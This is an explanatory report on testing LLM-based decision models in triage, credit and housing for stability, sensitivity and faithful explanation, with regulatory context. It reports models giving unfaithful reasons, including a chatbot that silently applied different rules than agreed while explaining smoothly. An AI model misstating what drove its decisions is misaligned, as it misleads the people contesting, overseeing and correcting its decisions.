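# Consistency, sensitivity and explainability in decision models built on large language models

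## How a language model is turned into a decision model

A decision model takes a description of a case and a set of options and returns a choice, a score or a ranking. Banks and hospitals have used simple ones for decades, mostly point scales and statistical formulas that need a filled-in form. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead take a case described in ordinary prose. Developers now build decision models on large language models for tasks such as medical triage, credit scoring and housing allocation.

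People want three things from a decision model built on a language model. Its answer should stay the same when the same case is reworded (roughly, consistency) and change when something relevant changes (sensitivity). The stated reasons should also match what drove the answer (explainability). These properties are harder to test than to state, partly because a language model on its own predicts text rather than making decisions. Turning that prediction into a decision, such as a ranked list of patients, takes a fair amount of additional machinery.

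Suppose an assistant in an emergency department ranks the waiting patients by urgency, from the short notes that a nurse types at the door. Three people are waiting:

- Patient A: man, 58, sudden chest pressure spreading to the left arm, blood pressure 68/40, skin cold and clammy. His family is very worried.
- Patient B: woman, 29, asthma, wheezing, inhaler has not helped. No oxygen reading yet.
- Patient C: woman, 74, fell at home, probably a broken hip, severe pain, normal blood pressure.

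Patient A is based on an example in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit of recent decision models. Patients B and C and their numbers are invented. The facts about a patient are the *case*. The note is one way of wording those facts, and the language model receives only the note.

### From the next token to a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a number $z_t$ (a logit) for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

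$$p(t \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program can take the most probable token each time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce different texts.

A developer gets from a language model to a decision in several steps, and most of them involve choices unrelated to the patient. The prompt first describes the case, then states what to judge and by what standard, and then lists the options, such as immediate, urgent and non-urgent, with a sentence defining each. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of decision models, writes these three parts as $x = (s, q, \mathcal{C})$, where $s$ is the supplied information, $q$ is the question and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of admissible outcomes, and defines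 the output as a probability for each outcome.

The list of options can cause errors. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 37 datasets. In an early version, the options were labelled with numbers, and the label "36" coincided with the answer to a question about atomic number 36, so the team switched to letters. A list can also be incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the options are, so when none of them fits, the wrong ones share all the probability unless the developer has added an option such as "cannot tell from this note". Adding such an option is not always enough. When Deußer and colleagues had a model sort customer requests into 150 categories or "out of scope", it put 77.6% of the requests that belonged in no category under "out of scope".

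Next comes the *readout*, the way in which a program takes a decision from the language model, and after it *aggregation*, which combines the results into a final choice or ranking. For patient A, the small model in Delaunay's example returned 0.896 for immediate, 0.061 for urgent and 0.043 for non-urgent. If immediate counts as 3, urgent as 2 and non-urgent as 1, the expected urgency is

$$3(0.896) + 2(0.061) + 1(0.043) \approx 2.85.$$

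Suppose patient B gets probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, for a score of 2.10, and patient C gets 0.15, 0.83 and 0.02, for a score of 2.13. Ranking by score puts C ahead of B. Sorting by the probability of "immediate" would put B ahead of C, and keeping only the most probable label would produce a tie. The language model's output is the same under all three rules, so a surprising ranking may well come from the aggregation rather than the model.

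Developers can also leave much more of the decision to the aggregation step. When a question weighs several factors, TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the documentation of a commercial decision model, advises developers to ask about each factor separately and combine the answers in code with their own formula. For triage, they could ask separate questions about breathing, circulation and consciousness, and combine the answers using weights that a doctor can inspect and change.

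### Three readouts

The most familiar readout is generated text. The model writes out some reasoning (a chain of thought) and ends with an answer, which a program then has to find in the text. The reasoning can work through steps that a snap answer would skip, and it leaves something behind that at least looks like an explanation. The drawback is that the answer depends on whichever reasoning happened to come out. If $r$ stands for a possible reasoning text, the probability of an answer $y$ is

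$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r),$$

and the sum runs over far too many texts for anyone to compute. A developer who wants to know how firm an answer is can run the same prompt many times and count, or can ask the model to write down a percentage, which is just more generated text.

Reading token probabilities avoids this. The developer labels the options A, B and C, ends the prompt where the answer letter would come, and reads the probabilities of those letters without letting the model write anything. Suppose they are 0.62, 0.25 and 0.10, with the remaining 0.03 on other tokens. Dividing the three by their sum, 0.97, gives 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The method makes sense only if the letters hold nearly all the probability before this division, and with a strict prompt they seem to. The two open models that Deußer and colleagues read this way put at least 93% of the probability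 on the valid labels for 99% of questions.

The third readout became a product in September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released Jev. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), the company's founder, Almeida, calls it the first "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking (many papers write "System 1"). Software sends Jev a description and one or more questions, and gets back a probability distribution over the declared options, with no text. Deußer and colleagues describe three types of question: a choice among up to 255 options, a score on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, and a yes/no question. Open models with the same interface followed within weeks, and OpenAI released a Decisions API in beta on 6 October. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reserves the term "decision model" for systems of this kind, which need a single pass through the network. A wider sense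 that covers all three readouts is more convenient for comparing them, since they all end in a decision.

Jev's architecture is secret, but the open models show how such a readout can work. In Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SecJev*, a family of models for security decisions, the network produces one vector at the end of each option's description and one at a final decision marker. A small trained component, the head, projects them to vectors $\mathbf{c}_k$ and $\mathbf{d}$ of the same length $m$ and scores option $k$ by how well they match:

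$$z_k = \frac{\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{c}_k}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This is the same softmax as before, over three options instead of a whole vocabulary.

The evidence so far suggests that this differs little from reading off answer letters, which one of the open models, Nimble, does after extra training. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi (2026) trained five readouts, including letter probabilities, on the same small language model with the same data, and all five reached between 81.3% and 82.0% accuracy. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter language model with a 4-billion-parameter one from the same series added 4 points on familiar kinds of data and 11 on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues report a similar result at 0.8 billion parameters, where their scoring head reached 90.5% and a version trained to produce a single answer token reached 90.0%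 at almost the same speed. Jev beat Qwen3.8-27B, an open model read through its token probabilities, on 27 of Deußer and colleagues' 37 datasets, but that result can't be credited to the readout because nobody outside TypeSafe knows how Jev was trained.

A language model answers much faster when it doesn't write text. On one desktop graphics card, Delaunay timed an 8-billion-parameter model at 4.9 seconds per multiple-choice question when it wrote a chain of thought and 0.074 seconds when the answer came from letter probabilities. A single-pass model of about the same size was only slightly faster, at 0.064 seconds.

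Almeida also claims that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that the answer always comes from the declared list. The model can still classify a dying patient as non-urgent, which is the error people worry about in triage. A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are right. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a model can return probabilities that add up to 1 and still be systematically overconfident, so someone has to check calibration on real data. A model that returns no text also gives no reasons for its answers, so any explanation has to come from outside the model, usually from changing the input and recording what happens to the output.

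### Scoring, comparing, ordering

Each readout can produce a ranking in more than one way. The simplest is to score every patient separately and sort by score, as in the example with expected urgency. Twenty patients need twenty runs, and a new arrival needs one more. Sorting always gives a valid order, possibly with ties, because numerical scores can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. But the model never compares two patients directly, so the ranking depends on a score of 2.13 meaning the same thing in every run. With only three urgency levels, many patients will also have very similar scores.

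In pairwise comparison, the model answers an easier question, namely which of two patients a doctor should see first. Twenty patients make $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs, or 380 runs if the developer also swaps the order of the two notes to check that the first one gets no advantage. The developer then combines the answers, for instance by counting how many comparisons each patient wins, but the answers may contradict each other. If A wins against C, C against B, and B against A, each patient has one win and no ranking agrees with all three answers.

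The third way puts all the notes into one prompt and asks for the whole order. This takes one run, and every patient is judged next to all the others. However, the prompt gets long, a note's position in it may affect the result, and a generated list can leave someone out or name someone twice. Single-pass models have a further problem because the number of possible orders grows quickly. Five patients have 120 orders, which would fit within Jev's limit of 255 options, but six have 720. A developer would then have to either ask which patient comes first, remove that patient and ask again, or go back to scores.

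### The requirements in the emergency department

The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. It helps to distinguish two senses of the word.

*Stability* means that the same case gets the same answer under rewording, reordering and repetition. For example, patient A stays first if the nurse writes "BP 68 over 40, sweaty and cold" instead. The usual measure is the *flip rate*, the share of cases whose decision changes between two versions of the input. If 14 of 200 notes get a different level after rewording, the flip rate is 7%. Some of those changes might have happened without rewording, so a tester also submits the same notes twice. If 4 of the 200 change, this *retest baseline* is 2%, and rewording accounts for roughly the other 5 percentage points.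 The baseline was zero for the single-pass models that Delaunay ran on his own machine, because identical requests returned bit-for-bit identical numbers.

*Coherence* means that a single ranking, or a single utility function (a rule that gives every option a number, higher for the preferred one), could have produced the answers to all the different questions. It requires *transitivity*, which means that if the assistant puts A ahead of C and C ahead of B, it should also put A ahead of B. A stable assistant can still fail this condition by giving the same circular answers every time.

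*Sensitivity* means that the answer changes in the right direction and by a fitting amount when a relevant fact changes. If patient A had a blood pressure of 125/80 and warm skin, the assistant should rate them less urgent, but not least urgent, because chest pressure is still a bad sign. An assistant that calls everyone urgent has a flip rate of zero but is not sensitive, because its answer never changes.

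*Explainability* means that a decision can be given reasons that people understand and that are *faithful*, meaning that they actually drove the decision. Suppose the assistant puts A first and cites his blood pressure, but swapping in a normal reading changes nothing, while deleting the sentence about his worried family moves him down to second. The explanation sounds right to a doctor but is unfaithful. The *driver*, the attribute that most influenced the decision as far as behaviour shows, was the family. An *attribution* would assign each part of the note a number for its influence on the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Here, A would have come second without the sentence about his family.

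### Where the requirements come from

Decision analysis, the study of how to make choices with several criteria, dealt with inconsistent human judgements long before language models existed. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, someone compares criteria in pairs. A doctor who calls breathing three times as important as circulation, and circulation twice as important as pain, should call breathing six times as important as pain. If she calls it only twice as important, her judgements are inconsistent. Saaty's consistency ratio compares the amount of inconsistency with that in randomly filled tables, and by convention she should revise her judgements if the ratio is above 0.1. Analysts also run sensitivity analyses, in which they change a weight or a value and check whether the winning option changes. The experiment is the same as with language models,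 but analysts usually hope the winner won't change, so "sensitivity" has a slightly different connotation in their field.

In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Supporting Multi-Criteria Decision Modelling Method DEX*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič describe how they had two chatbots build a model for choosing an electric car in June 2025. Their method, DEX, uses rule tables that must cover every combination of inputs and must never give a worse result for a better input. The chatbots were very good at proposing criteria. But when ChatGPT rated the cars, it applied different rules from the ones agreed earlier, and its explanation read so smoothly that only careful reading revealed the change. The trial was informal and those chatbots are now old. Still, the researchers could catch the error only because the agreed rules were written down.

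The method for testing stability and sensitivity comes from behavioural software testing, in which a tester changes a program's input and checks the output without needing to see inside the program. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Tongshuang Wu, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh used this approach in CheckList, a procedure for testing language software. Its invariance tests alter a detail that should not matter, such as a place name in a customer's complaint, and count how many predictions change. Its directional tests make a change that should affect the prediction in a known way. For example, adding a hostile sentence to a review should not make the predicted sentiment more favourable. Both tests need only the expected relation between two outputs, not the correct answer for either input, which makes them useful in fields like triage, where experts disagree.

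Three of the same four researchers had already shaped the third tradition, explainable AI, with their 2016 method LIME. LIME removes parts of an input at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula whose weights serve as attributions. SHAP, from 2017, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the prediction among the parts. Language models then made explanations easier to get, since anyone can ask them for their reasons. Delaunay cites studies from 2020 onwards which found that these reasons often convince readers without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

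## Why the three properties are required

### Consistency

Two nurses could describe patient B, the woman with asthma, in different words. One types "wheezing, inhaler has not helped" and the other types "wheezy, no relief from own inhaler". The difference reflects the nurses' habits, not the state of her lungs. If it moves her from second place to third, she waits longer because of which nurse met her at the door.

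The same thought applied to two patients is the legal principle of treating like cases alike. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026), a study of language models that rank homeless households and emergency patients, connects this principle to procedural justice. Procedural justice is the part of fairness that concerns how a decision is made rather than who gains from it. The paper's argument covers coherence as well as stability. When pairwise answers run in a circle, any final order has to contradict one of them. The aggregation method or the tie-breaking rule determines which one, and therefore who is ranked last.

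Pokharel and colleagues add that such arbitrariness matters most when one system decides many cases. A nurse's quirk in judgment affects only the patients on her shifts, but if two hundred hospitals buy a model with the same quirk, a patient can't avoid it by going to another of them.

It is also a security problem if wording can change the answer, because anyone who knows which wording works can then change it. A consultant who has filled in a thousand housing applications will learn the phrases that raise a score, and will probably charge for them. An applicant who writes in a second language without help won't know them, so the ranking will partly measure access to advice.

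### Sensitivity

If adding a normal blood pressure to patient A's note does not change the assistant's probabilities, blood pressure had no part in its answer. If adding his cold skin and the pain in his arm does not change them either, the assistant is giving the answer it would give for any man with chest trouble, or possibly for any note of the same length.

A single unchanged label is much weaker evidence. If A's blood pressure fell from 68/40 to 60/35, he would still need immediate care, and "immediate" is the highest level available, so his label should stay the same. Sensitivity requires that relevant facts affect the model's output when they should, which is easier to see in a score than in a label.

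Sensitivity also matters because the information about a case can change. Patient B has no oxygen reading yet. If the reading comes back dangerously low and her place in the queue stays the same, the nurse measured it for nothing. Similarly, a credit applicant who pays off a debt on the lender's advice does not improve their chances of approval if the model ignores debts.

People disagree about which facts are relevant to a decision and in which direction they should count. In homeless services, Pokharel and colleagues point out, policies often direct caseworkers to put the most vulnerable households first, while the outcomes used to judge caseworkers favour households that would benefit most. A severe addiction might raise a household's priority under the first standard and lower it under the second. A tester can't call either change in priority an error until the agency has written down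 which standard it wants.

### Explainability

In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explainable AI for language models, Herrera (2025) says explanations serve two purposes. One is moral, because people need reasons in order to challenge a decision. Herrera's example is a loan applicant whom a lender has refused. She can only say that she disagrees unless she learns the reasons, which may show that the lender has recorded a debt she paid off years ago, or that the model marked her down for her postcode.

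Explanations also let people examine how the system works and find its errors. A hospital can learn from an accuracy figure that its assistant misplaces one patient in twenty, but not why. If the developers learn that the sentence about patient A's worried family was the main reason for his ranking, they know what to fix and which other patients to recheck. Developers may want an attribution for every phrase in the note, whereas a patient needs a sentence or two in plain language, so one explanation rarely serves both.

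Applicants contesting a decision and developers correcting a model both need faithful reasons, meaning the ones that drove the decision. If a stated reason did not drive a loan refusal, an applicant can disprove it and still not get the loan, and a developer who trusts it will fix the wrong problem.

### Objections

The most natural objection is that accuracy is all that counts. If the assistant sends the right patient in first, why care whether it would have done so with another note? Part of the reply is arithmetic. Suppose every case has exactly one right answer, and $f$ is the flip rate between two wordings. In each flipped case the two answers differ, so at least one of them is wrong, and therefore

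$$\text{average error rate over both wordings} \;\ge\; \frac{f}{2}.$$

If a model gives two answers for each of 200 notes and the two differ for 14 notes, at least 14 of the 400 answers, or 3.5%, are wrong. A tester can calculate this minimum without knowing the right answers, which is useful because they are often unavailable. For example, a bank never finds out whether the people it refused loans would have repaid.

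The objection is still correct that accuracy comes before stability. In an emergency department, a model that is right 95% of the time and changes its decision on 4% of notes is better than one that is right 80% of the time and never does. The need for stability is a reason to keep improving the more accurate model and to find out whom its remaining errors affect.

Human deciders vary too, often by more than they realise. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company where two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by 55%. It would be odd to reject a model for varying less than the people it replaces, so a fair comparison measures the variation of both. But these professions already treat human variation as a defect. Pokharel and colleagues note that standard instruments such as the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level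 scale for triage nurses, exist to make rankings more consistent. Consistency is also much easier to check in a model than in a nurse, because a tester can submit the same note to the model a hundred times, whereas a nurse would remember the patient.

Novikova and colleagues list some benefits of inconsistency. Varied answers help with brainstorming, and a user who notices contradictory outputs may check them more carefully instead of relying on them. The second benefit depends on seeing more than one output, but the nurse normally sees one ranking and can't tell from her screen that another wording would have produced a different one.

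A subtler objection concerns options that are nearly equal. Patients B and C differed by only 0.03 in expected urgency, and it seems pedantic to require so small a gap to persist under every rewording. A lottery can be a fair way to choose between people with equally strong claims, and authorities use lotteries to allocate school places and housing. The model's variation across rewordings, the objection goes, could serve the same purpose.

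Score changes caused by wording are a poor substitute for a lottery. A fair draw gives both people the same chance, and someone has decided to hold it. Wording may favour the same kind of patient every time, for instance the one whose relative speaks fluently to the nurse. A better response to near-ties is for the hospital to set a margin, such as 0.10, within which scores count as tied, and then go by waiting time or draw lots. Swaps inside that margin would no longer count as failures. Whether a gap comes out as 0.09 or 0.11 will still depend on luck, but the hospital will have chosen where that matters.

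The last objection to explainability is that a convincing but unfaithful reason may do more harm than no reason, because the nurse stops looking further into the case. The objection seems right about a rule that every decision must come with some explanation, since such a rule would mostly produce text that is fluent but not necessarily faithful. It is much weaker against a requirement that reasons be faithful, because without a reason the refused applicant has nothing to contest and the developer has nothing to repair. Anyone with access to the model can also test some reasons, such as "She would have been seen first if her oxygen had been below 90%", by changing the number. An operator who has only untested, generated reasons would do better to label them as such or leave them out.

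### A stable model can still be wrong or unfair

A decision model can be consistent, sensitive and explainable and still be inaccurate or unfair. For example, an assistant could score urgency sensibly and then subtract 0.5 from every woman's score. Patient B would drop from 2.10 to 1.60 and patient C from 2.13 to 1.63. A fourth patient, a man with a deep cut on his hand and a score of 1.70, would then go ahead of both.

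This assistant would pass every test so far. Rewording a case doesn't change its rankings, which are coherent because they all come from a single score. If patient B's oxygen falls, her score rises by as much as it should. The assistant's developers can give a complete and faithful account of how it works, including the subtraction. That account would expose the bias but wouldn't remove it. A stability test wouldn't detect the bias, because it changes only the wording of a case, and the patient's sex is one of the facts. That takes a separate fairness test, such as changing the patient's sex and holding everything else fixed.

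Pokharel and colleagues say that their own measures can't detect a judge who is biased in a perfectly consistent way. They also mention the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that American communities used for many years to rank homeless households. Its fixed scoring gives the same total for the same answers, but researchers found racial bias in it, and it was poor at predicting what would happen to people. It has since fallen out of favour.

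Fairness between groups doesn't guarantee stability either. If a hospital randomly reordered its whole queue every hour, men and women would wait equally long on average, but patient A might die waiting.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws impose duties that correspond to parts of these arguments. The older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where the GDPR allows such decisions, it generally gives the person a right to contest them. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation.

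The EU's Court of Justice settled much of that argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Viennese court handling her case observed that this score was hard to reconcile with the refusal, and worried that companies could supply false information if nobody could check it.

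In the full judgment (available on BAILII), the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be faithful, in the sense used in this report, and it must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse its operator from explaining it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

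The Court also suggested that an explanation could tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, according to *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a press release on the ruling. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it indirectly requires sensitivity and consistency too. "With €300 less debt you would have got the contract" can be true only if the model responds to debt, and it is little help if the model rejects the next application because of its wording. The Court set no figure for how closely an explanation must match the model.

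These GDPR rights apply only to automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rights may therefore still apply in a hospital where nurses approve every ranking without reading it.

The AI Act, the newer law, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, one of its lists of such systems, includes credit scoring and emergency triage. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, comes closest to a stability requirement. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. This isn't quite stability as used here, since a model could be right 90% of the time every month and still change its decision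 when notes are reworded. A further paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people, which would plausibly cover nurses' varying shorthand.

Article 15 sets no maximum flip rate or minimum accuracy. Providers declare their own accuracy levels and metrics, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 doesn't mention sensitivity by name, although a triage model that ignored blood pressure could hardly reach an appropriate accuracy.

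Articles 13 and 14 protect the people who work with the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the accuracy and robustness established in testing, and any known circumstances that affect them. A provider who knows that abbreviations change the ranking would presumably have to disclose this. Hospitals and banks must also be able to interpret the output, but the instructions must describe how the system can help explain its output only "where applicable". The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that human overseers be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Both articles impose duties of explainability towards the operator, but again set no numerical threshold.

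Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system, with some exceptions, can ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

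Most of these AI Act duties are not yet in force. The EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, days before the duties were due to start. The law postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 to 15, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The postponement was partly due to delays in writing the technical standards, which are the most likely place for measurable thresholds to appear.

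Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027.

### Credit refusals in the United States

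American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This is close to the European Court's wording and also requires explanations to be faithful.

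The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants the same specific reasons, even when the algorithm makes them hard to identify. The circular interprets existing law, so the duty doesn't depend on whether the Bureau keeps the circular in force. Neither the Act nor Regulation B sets a test for how well the stated reasons must match the model. The closest they come to a numerical standard is the regulation's commentary, which advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

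## Stability under rewording, reordering and repetition

None of these laws sets a limit on how often a decision may change when the facts stay the same. A tester can measure how often it changes as a flip rate, but answers change for several unrelated reasons, and the rate is hard to interpret unless the tester measures the effect of each separately. Patient B, the woman with asthma, illustrates most of these reasons because the assistant was unsure about her. It assigned probabilities of 0.30 to immediate, 0.50 to urgent and 0.20 to non-urgent.

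### The same request, submitted twice

The most obvious reason is sampling. A program that draws tokens at random does so at a set *temperature* $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p_T(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, the most probable token gets nearly all the probability. If the assistant drew patient B's label at $T = 1$, two runs on the same note would agree with probability $0.30^2 + 0.50^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.38$.

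Current models usually answer far more consistently than that. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to keep a premature baby with severe brain bleeding on a ventilator, and asked each model ten times at temperature 1. For the median model, at least nine of the ten answers agreed in 82% of cases. Yet in 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes of 25 physicians. How much a model's answers varied was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were, so a nurse who gets the same answer twice can't conclude that most doctors would agree with it.

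Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but some variation can remain. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may order its additions differently when it is busy, and if two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can decide which one is chosen. In a long chain of thought, one changed word can change the rest of the text. In 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts.

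The effect on final decisions is smaller. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, submitted 100 moral scenarios three times each to five models, with and without reasoning. Depending on the model and reasoning setting, the verdict varied between repeats on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Three of the models ran at temperature zero and two at their providers' default settings, so this range includes variation from both rounding and sampling.

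A provider may also replace the model behind an unchanged product. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their dilemmas on GPT-5.6 Sol, the majority answer differed from that of GPT-5.2 in 6 of the 50 cases. If a hospital tests its assistant only once and then accepts every update, its test results will soon be for a model it no longer uses.

### Wording, order and labels

A reworded note is a different sequence of tokens, so every calculation in the network starts from different numbers. Training makes notes with the same meaning produce similar results, but doesn't guarantee equal ones. A small shift doesn't matter for patient A, with 0.896 on immediate, but for patient B, moving 0.10 from urgent to immediate produces a tie.

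Earlier language models were extremely sensitive to such changes. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and separators, shifted the accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter model by up to 76 percentage points. That finding is still cited, but it doesn't describe current models well.

The order of the options matters because language models read from left to right, so a model's reading of each option can take into account only the options before it. A model may also favour the letter A whatever A stands for. A tester can detect both effects by shuffling the options, matching each answer letter to its option and counting how often the chosen option changes.

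### Gains and losses

People choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that threatened 600 people. Most participants preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain, but few preferred it when the description said that 400 would die. The facts are identical, so a stable decision model should give the same answer to both versions.

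Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, use "framing" for something slightly different. They offered 20 models choices between two gambles and then turned every win into a loss. One pair was an 80% chance of 5,000 against 3,500 for certain. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so someone who cares only about averages takes it. When the amounts are losses, the same person prefers to lose 3,500 for certain. A consistent model should therefore reverse its choice, and the measure is

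$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \bigl|\,p(\text{gain}) - (1 - p(\text{loss}))\,\bigr|,$$

where $p$ is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option and $X$ is the set of situations tested.

This measure penalises caution as well as instability. A cautious person might take the certain gain of 3,500 and also accept the certain loss of 3,500, because the alternative is worse on average and riskier. A single utility function can produce both choices, yet this person gets the lowest possible score.

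The order of the gambles and the switch between gains and losses hardly affected the choices of models trained for reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Both had a strong effect on conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, stronger than on the 360 people who took part in the same experiment. But Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles, and in one pair the average payoffs were 33 and 32.64, so close that almost anyone would find it hard to choose.

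### Other questions in the same request

Software can save time by asking a single-pass model several questions about a case in one request, but the earlier questions can then affect the answers to later ones. Delaunay tested this with Tev1, a family of open models. For a triage note, one question was about the urgency level and the other was whether the patient needed immediate care, yes or no. With the 0.8-billion-parameter model, asking both together changed the yes/no answer for 11.7% of 900 texts. On one of the three datasets, accuracy on the yes/no question fell from 92.0% to 82.7%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, only 0.1% to 0.2% of answers changed.

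Two controls on 450 texts suggest that the interference comes mainly from reading a related question first, rather than from the longer prompt. When the yes/no question came second, 22.4% of the small model's answers to it changed, compared with 0.9% when it came first. Pairing it with an irrelevant question (whether the text was in English) also changed only 0.9% of the answers.

The figures of 11.7% and 22.4% are hard to reconcile. Delaunay describes the 450 texts as a subset of the 900, but 22.4% of 450 is 101 changed answers and 11.7% of 900 is 105, so the other 450 texts would account for only four. The order of the questions, or some other detail of the requests, may have differed between the two runs. Either rate would be far too high for triage. SecJev, the family of security models, avoids the problem because its software gives each question its own copy of the case.

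### Running the test

A stability test starts with realistic cases, perhaps 200 triage notes. The tester writes several variants of each note, changing one kind of thing at a time, and people who know the field check that the variants mean the same as the original. A program then submits each variant several times, keeping the model version, temperature and readout the same throughout. It submits the original note just as often to provide the retest baseline.

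The repetitions matter because a tester who runs each version only once can't separate the effect of wording from that of sampling. Suppose the assistant is choosing between two levels and gives its usual answer to a note in 90% of runs. Two runs on identical text then differ $2(0.9)(0.1) = 18\%$ of the time. If the tester instead takes the majority answer from five runs, two such majorities on identical text differ only 1.7% of the time, so if the majorities for two wordings differ more often than that, the wording is probably the cause. Patients normally get a single run, though, so the hospital should also know the 18% figure.

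For $n$ cases, the flip rate is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq y_i'],$$

where $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the decisions on two versions of case $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Researchers count flips in different ways. Chandak and colleagues compare each run with the majority answer from the retest instead of comparing runs with each other. By their count, the assistant in the example has a baseline of 10%, not 18%, so flip rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

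With more than two versions of a case, a tester can report *pairwise agreement*, the share of pairs of versions that get the same decision. If $k_c$ of $m$ versions get answer $c$, it is

$$A = \frac{\sum_c k_c(k_c - 1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

If four of five wordings get the answer "urgent" and one gets "immediate", the pairwise agreement is $12/20 = 0.60$, even though 80% of the wordings get the majority answer.

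Labels hide smaller movements. *Total variation distance* compares two whole probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

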